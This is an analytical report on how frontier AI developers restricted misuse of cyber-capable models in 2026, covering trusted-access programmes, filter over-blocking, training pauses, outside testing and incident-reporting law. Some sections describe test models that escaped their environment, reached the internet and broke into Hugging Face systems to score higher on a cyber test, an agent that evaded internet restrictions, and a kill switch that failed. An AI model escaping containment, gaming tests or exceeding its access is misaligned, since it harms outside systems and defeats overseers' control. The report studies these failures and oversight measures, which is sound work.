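Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In June, Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without its cyber filters, and planned to give selected biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters on. Biologists don't need help breaking into computer systems, so keeping the cyber filters on limits the damage if a biologist's account is stolen.

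Anthropic has since let more organisations apply for access. It says that by November, those doing security or biomedical work could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Business customers outside the cyber programme could also use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). This gives them the model's help with a defensive task without access to its other capabilities.

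Early users reported further gains. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on measures of flaw discovery. An unnamed security firm said that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic chose to publish both accounts, so they may not reflect the typical customer's experience.

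### Daybreak and the limits on Astra

OpenAI launched Daybreak, its programme for defenders, in May 2026 with three levels of access, according to CyberScoop. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers for approved defenders, Blue and Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes Blue as the entry point for most company security teams and Red as a more restricted tier for specialists.

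OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, the first model it classed as Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra to the public in September but kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to extend access afterwards through Daybreak Blue.

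| Form of access | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software | Mythos models for defensive security work |
| Anthropic's biology programme | Selected biomedical researchers | Biology and chemistry work, with cyber filters still on |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved security teams | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking fixes |
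| Daybreak Red | "Trusted customer partners" | Authorised attack tests and research on whether flaws are exploitable |
| Astra's first testers | US government and unnamed companies | Astra's full cyber abilities |

OpenAI says it will also provide $1 billion in subsidised access, training and partnerships under the name Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. Daybreak appears to have no public repair figures comparable to Anthropic's. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. This gives the company a commercial reason to approve many customers despite the security risk of doing so.

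### Does a head start help defenders?

The case for trusted access is that defenders who get a capable model first can remove software flaws while few attackers are able to find them. Anthropic expects many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. If one of them releases such a model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software at much lower cost.

The argument works only if someone fixes the flaws in time. As OpenAI puts it, "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." Someone has to confirm each flaw, tell the software's maintainers, write and test a fix, and get users to install it.

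Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, shows how far fixing flaws can lag behind finding them. The table gives the number rated high or critical by 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Estimates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
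| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Nobody had checked some of those reports, because certain maintainers asked to receive the model's findings directly. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 confirmed fixes out of 1,596 reports, or 6%. If both counts cover the same reports, maintainers had fixed about 2% of the less serious flaws, so they were dealing with the worst ones first.

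Anthropic offers several reasons for the low numbers. Many reports were recent, and the industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. The company may also have missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But it acknowledges that the model is adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. At a rate of 75 fixes a month, maintainers would need about 17 months to fix those and the 455 reported flaws still open.

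Companies have fixed flaws in their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, though these may have been less serious than the open-source flaws. A company can assign paid staff to its own code, while an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project often has to wait for a volunteer. The head-start argument is therefore much stronger for large software companies than for the volunteer projects on which many of their products depend.

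Users also have to install a fix after it is written. Suppose it takes 30 days to confirm and report a flaw, 14 days to fix it (the average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found), and 60 days for most users to install the update. Defenders would then need a head start of at least 104 days, and longer if the flaw had to wait in a queue.

A head start in finding new flaws also doesn't protect organisations from old ones. In the attacks of autumn 2026, intruders mostly used cheap models, many of them open-weight, to exploit known weaknesses such as forgotten access keys. An organisation that has not secured its keys would gain little from access to Mythos.

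Some security specialists doubt Anthropic's account of the programme. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that the company asked the public to trust it without releasing details. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic had updated its public list of findings only twice and that the data contained many discrepancies, though it agreed that AI tools are valuable for finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since they would help attackers exploit unfixed software, but this does not explain why it could not publish accurate totals more often.

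Both companies have begun to put more effort into fixing flaws. Anthropic plans to shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and helping users install the fixes. It has also funded work to help open-source maintainers sort through reports. For volunteer projects, paying for more of the maintainers' time would probably protect more users than another scan.

### Complaints that filters block legitimate work

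When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some of the blocked requests were dangerous, so the false-alarm rate was lower than that, but most were probably harmless because malicious users are rare. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, a filter that triggered in 95% of malicious sessions and 4% of the rest would stop 95 malicious sessions in a million and interrupt about 40,000 harmless ones. That is about 420 harmless sessions interrupted for each malicious one stopped.

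The average is also a poor guide to how the filters affect security researchers and biologists, whose everyday work falls within the filtered subjects. The French technology site Developpez reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* that security experts found Fable 5 frustrating because even simple tasks such as analysing code set off its filters. Some considered this reason enough not to use the model.

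Some of these blocks were mistakes, but others were deliberate. Fable's filters are meant to block penetration testing, the kind of authorised attack that red teams carry out, because a criminal could ask for the same help. More accurate filters would no longer block people analysing ordinary code, but penetration testers would still need trusted access.

In June, about 100 security leaders made a related complaint about the US government's ban on Fable 5. They argued that the ban deprived defenders of a useful tool while a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI took its place, according to Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. Their argument also applies to company filters, though less strongly, because a filtered model remains available for most other work.

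Biologists have at least as much reason to object. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrow filters were enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. One test involved a step in designing the viruses that carry gene therapies, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's own protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 made parts of their drug-design work about ten times as fast, and biologists whose requests go to an older model may miss much of that benefit.

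Anthropic replies that it accepted overly broad filters to release Fable 5 sooner, and that it would narrow them over time. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. It could show that the filters had become more accurate, not just more lenient, by publishing how often the old and new versions block the same sets of harmless and harmful requests. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, although a newer model, Opus 5, answers them.

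OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users' work more at launch than the company ultimately wants. They can interrupt work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when an AI agent runs for a long time. If the system that watches for unauthorised actions by the model pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. But stronger safeguards need not cause more false alarms. In its wider safety tests, OpenAI found that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

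### Why Anthropic paused general releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause on general release. This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

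Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and said its safeguards were as robust as the previous version's. The two positions are compatible, because filters that are good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and each missed request leads to a successful attack 2% of the time with the current model and 20% with the next. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, 100 would get through in either case, but successful attacks would rise from 2 to 20. To keep them at 2, the developer would need a filter that misses only 1 in 1,000.

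Anthropic could perhaps have released its new models sooner with broader filters, as it did in June, but that would have blocked more legitimate work. Pausing delays the benefits for everyone and costs the company sales. The pause covers only general release, so it does not by itself prevent Anthropic from giving new models to vetted defenders.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. The explanation Johnson quotes gives no figure for the standard the filters must meet. Unless Anthropic publishes that figure, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the filters have met the standard when general releases resume.

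## Safety teams, release decisions and pauses

At the leading frontier developers, safety staff run tests and give advice, but senior executives decide whether to release a model or stop training one. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. These pauses applied to models that the public could not yet use, so they did not address misuse of models already available.

### Who turns a test result into a decision

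At OpenAI, testers report to the Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive or a delegate makes release decisions, subject to review by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on that committee until 2024.

A nonprofit is also supposed to oversee OpenAI, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over the restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit exercises less oversight than the agreements were meant to provide. It thinks the nonprofit may lack the staff and access to do more, but acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

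Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the decision on whether to proceed to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who manages the policy. If they decided to proceed, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, plans for dealing with a dangerous model went to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. A named executive is easier to hold responsible than a council, though a council may be less vulnerable to one person's bias. Under each arrangement, the company itself makes the decision.

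Staff can still influence release decisions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

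Some problems appear only after planned testing ends. In July, OpenAI let a few staff use a model designed for long tasks and found new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It paused their access and used the failures to design new tests, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three groups in December 2023, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, and Superalignment studied how to align AI that surpasses human intelligence.

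OpenAI reorganised its safety work several times after that. It disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Obsolete also reported in April 2025 that the company's top official for catastrophic risk had stepped down. In early 2026 OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team and moved its members to other teams (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro took over Preparedness in February.

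In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, when a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the reply to the article.

Both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work on separate subjects, including biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to Jain. The two sides disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", so the company's denial cannot mean that nothing changed.

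Under the new arrangement, specialists who work beside the people building a model may hear about a problem sooner and get it fixed more easily. But they may also find it harder to object when their colleagues are waiting to release the model. Constantin is mainly concerned that no single team now sees every risk. For example, an AI agent that operates biological design software raises both biological and software risks, and each specialist might leave the problem to the other. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could prevent this, but only if someone brings them the whole problem.

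In the two months after the reported change, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its remaining safety staff could evidently still reach conclusions inconvenient for the company. Outsiders cannot tell from those decisions whether the testing was as thorough as before.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the attack as an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The attack was unintended behaviour during testing rather than misuse, because no outsider had directed it.

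The incident still changed how OpenAI plans for misuse, because a criminal who got past the safeguards could use a similar model for the same kind of attack. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Some safeguards, such as monitoring, can stop an attack whether a person requested it or the model began it unprompted.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model is just as dangerous when planning for misuse, because developers also decide how strong the filters should be based on what they think the model can do.

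OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in public products, tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging evidence about unintended behaviour, although the model may have detected that it was being tested. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because a model that reliably stays within its instructions could still follow instructions from a criminal.

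### Three training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic postponed a training run later in the year. Some work continued during all three pauses.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more alignment work during training |
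| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for outside software developers | No live internet access during frontier training; a faster way to halt a job |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | More staff on safety; a trial 14-day wait before new frontier models assist capabilities research |

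OpenAI announced its first pause in August, but part of it began earlier. Axios reported on 30 July that Altman had said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. OpenAI also stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold until 28 August, and a few small experiments were still on hold in September.

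The second pause followed a less serious escape on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). It did not announce the incident or the pause until 25 September.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. That was a clear improvement on July, when nothing was monitoring the model. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more measures against such behaviour. In November, OpenAI's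 *Managing frontier AI risk* said that a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a similar pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it also reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test. By late September, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报.

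### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the 30 November essay that disclosed the pause on general releases, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress was not satisfactory by January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

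Smaller research projects continued. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) cites a report that more than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Johnson reports that Anthropic had separately limited its employees' use of another frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

Anthropic presents the delay as a significant sacrifice because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, though other news may have affected the price.

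Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that Anthropic gave anything up by pausing pretraining. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage. Anthropic could answer this by showing its original schedule to the outside assessors who already work inside the company.

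### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is low mainly because it assumes that research continues. Anthropic's staff can still test ideas in smaller experiments with existing models, then use the results when pretraining begins. If the company had stopped all research for six weeks, the effect would probably have been much larger.

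The figure of two to three days also depends on the group's wider forecast. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their forecast focuses on AI that can speed up its own development, so the figure is not a specific estimate of when a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

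Anthropic's planned wait could matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that the wait, if it applied throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated a delay of 37 days for superintelligence, a different milestone. They explain that researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

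Some critics consider both measures far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls for a full stop and finds 14 days plainly inadequate. Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement, because it thinks making AI safe will take many more years. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take and whether China would agree to slow down too.

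The best argument for the delay is that it gives Anthropic six weeks to improve security, which could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the company's filters, identity checks or account bans. Better security could therefore prevent serious misuse of the next model, even if the delay didn't make that model any less capable. The strength of this argument depends on what Anthropic's security team gets done by January.

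A short delay also gives a company practice at stopping, and might encourage its rivals to delay too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were "a good first step". But he wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies, and companies to use the time to build serious preventive controls. Anthropic has explained how it will use the time, but its delay does not bind other companies.

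### Resignations and what staffing can reveal

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded in a personal capacity, putting the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judging current models to be low-risk. Hubinger shares part of Coxon's concern but has chosen to stay at the company.

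By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The September pause and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra support the claim about slowing down, but they do not address the criticism of its culture. A company can make good decisions after an incident even if its staff still find it hard to raise problems beforehand.

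Robinson's criticism is more relevant to misuse than Coxon's is, because outsiders rely on OpenAI's safety reports to learn how well its safeguards work. But showing that a particular report was wrong would take evidence of a misleading test result or an ignored warning.

Other safety leaders left OpenAI with less public explanation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. People leave jobs for many reasons, including better offers and exhaustion, so the number of departures is weak evidence of the quality of a company's safeguards. Independent accounts of the same specific failure from several people are much stronger evidence. A lack of resignations doesn't prove that the safeguards work, either, because employees may keep quiet to protect their careers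 or their shares.

Departures can weaken a safety programme even when nobody leaves in protest. A new leader may not know why an old test failed or which weaknesses a model had last year. OpenAI had replaced Heidecke with Jain as head of safety systems by September. It would be more worrying if such a post stayed empty for months while the company kept releasing more capable models.

The number of new safety staff is also a poor measure of safety on its own. The engineers Anthropic moved from product work may need time to learn their new jobs, and the announcements give no indication of how long they will stay. Better measures would be how often safety staff object to a release, how often executives overrule them, and whether problems appear afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish this information without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

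## Outside testing and legal duties

Governments and private evaluators now test some frontier models before release. In Britain and the United States, they test by agreement with the developer and cannot block a release because of a bad result. California law mainly requires developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. EU law also requires incident reports, and it requires developers to evaluate their models, reduce severe risks and keep the models secure. Of the authorities covered here, only the European Commission has an explicit legal power to take a frontier model off the market because of its risks.

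### What the government institutes can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons, and how well their safeguards work. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

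Early access gives a developer time to fix a problem before the public can exploit it, but often not much. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and AISI published its results on 1 December.

Neither institute is a regulator, so a developer can decline a test, or release a model after a test with worrying results. The institutes can still persuade the developer, warn other parts of government and publish what they find. Developers and institutes keep most of the terms of access private, so outsiders cannot tell what an institute has agreed to leave out. An institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and AISI regularly does.

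### The Zero Energy test

AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that a later version of the model solved that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

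Those ranges contained weaknesses that AISI had planted for a model to find. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range represents the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Each model started with a computer on the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the research section. AISI gave it no guidance beyond that objective.

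| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

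Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The results show that the models can reliably break into Zero Energy, but every run attacked the same network, so how often they would succeed elsewhere is much less certain.

The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The attackers of autumn 2026, by contrast, mostly used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster.

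AISI also said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. This is useful outside evidence, because OpenAI had published few details when it first classed Astra as Critical. The test can show a model meeting one of the threshold's two conditions, which is devising a new attack on a hardened target from a general goal. Because the test used a single network, it cannot show that a model meets the other condition, finding flaws in "many" critical systems.

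### What the test leaves open

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ways the test was easier for the models than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security fixes.

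A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The test is therefore weaker evidence about how well a model can break in from the internet than about what it can do once inside.

Other features of the test may have led AISI to underestimate the danger. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. A larger network would take longer to explore, but intruders often get in through neglected systems.

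AISI has so far reported results on the Zero Energy range only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other developers' models. Until it does, the results cannot show whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

### From a test result to advice

The NCSC published its response on the same day as AISI's results. It called them "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises its three priorities:

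- **Internet-facing systems:** Disconnect whatever does not need to be online. Monitor the rest continuously and install security fixes "within hours (rather than days)".
- **Old technology:** Replace or remove any internet-facing system that staff cannot scan, update or monitor, and assume until then that an intruder may already be inside.
- **Everything else:** Strengthen logins, keep tested backups, rehearse the response to an attack and remove unsupported software.

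The NCSC cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. "Possible" does not appear on the UK probability yardstick, so the phrase is less precise than the agency's formal forecasts.

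The urgency comes partly from open-weight models, which the NCSC expects to reach comparable cyber skills during 2027. It relies on AISI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, that lag would end between January and March 2027. However, AISI warned earlier in the year that its measurements did not predict whether open models would match the sudden jumps that began with Mythos Preview. The NCSC's forecast of "during 2027" sensibly allows for a longer delay.

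The advice to put internet-facing systems first is sound. A configuration mistake let the models in the test skip that stage, but the real break-ins of autumn 2026 often began with exposed systems. The demand for fixes within hours will be the hardest to meet, because a small council may have nobody on duty overnight and a hasty update can itself interrupt a service. For such organisations, taking a system off the internet is probably the better first step, since it protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

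### Private evaluators inside the companies

Two arrangements from late 2026 give private evaluators closer access than a few weeks with a finished model. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

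| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | A separate agreed scope for each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Developer's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement appears to give the evaluator more freedom. Someone with an employee's access may find a problem that nobody thought to put in a contract, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to ask before looking elsewhere. OpenAI could also redact a lot as "confidential information", because a company can treat most unpublished test results as confidential. Much depends on how each company uses these powers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to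 publish, so METR's terms do not apply to all of its outside testing.

OpenAI's advantage is that its four outside evaluators use different methods, so they are less likely to miss the same problems. METR works with both companies, which may eventually allow some comparison. But all four are known mainly for studying how models work or what they do without being instructed to. Confirming that a model does not deceive its developer does not test whether a criminal could get past its filters. Checks on biological and cyber misuse still depend more on the government institutes and specialist contractors.

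Anthropic's comparison to bank examiners fails because examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is involved because Anthropic invited it. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act are in force and apply to the largest developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will also apply to them when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

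| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of the framework and model report where needed, under the Code of Practice | A safety framework |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
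| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the Code | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act, while those that refuse must show compliance in some other way. The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

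A developer with a worldwide turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California's attorney general can sue for penalties, but the state's act creates no procedure for approving or blocking a release.

California's definition of a reportable incident leaves out most misuse. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. Developers would not have to report a criminal who used a model to defraud a thousand people separately, or most of the break-ins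 that agencies described in autumn 2026.

Even the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company, may have fallen outside the definition because nobody was hurt. It would have qualified if OpenAI's models had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The act therefore gives the state early notice of only a few near misses, although these are the incidents it could learn from with the least harm.

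Its more useful provision may be that large developers can face penalties for breaking their own published frameworks. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable. It also gives developers a reason to promise less and to word their promises vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a vague promise was broken.

### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It serves as the company's official framework under California's act and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

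OpenAI can use two documents to meet its legal duties without making everything in the Preparedness Framework a legal commitment. That is a reasonable way to keep experimental ideas out of a compliance document. But it may make OpenAI's stricter promises harder to enforce, since California's penalty applies to the framework a developer adopts under the act.

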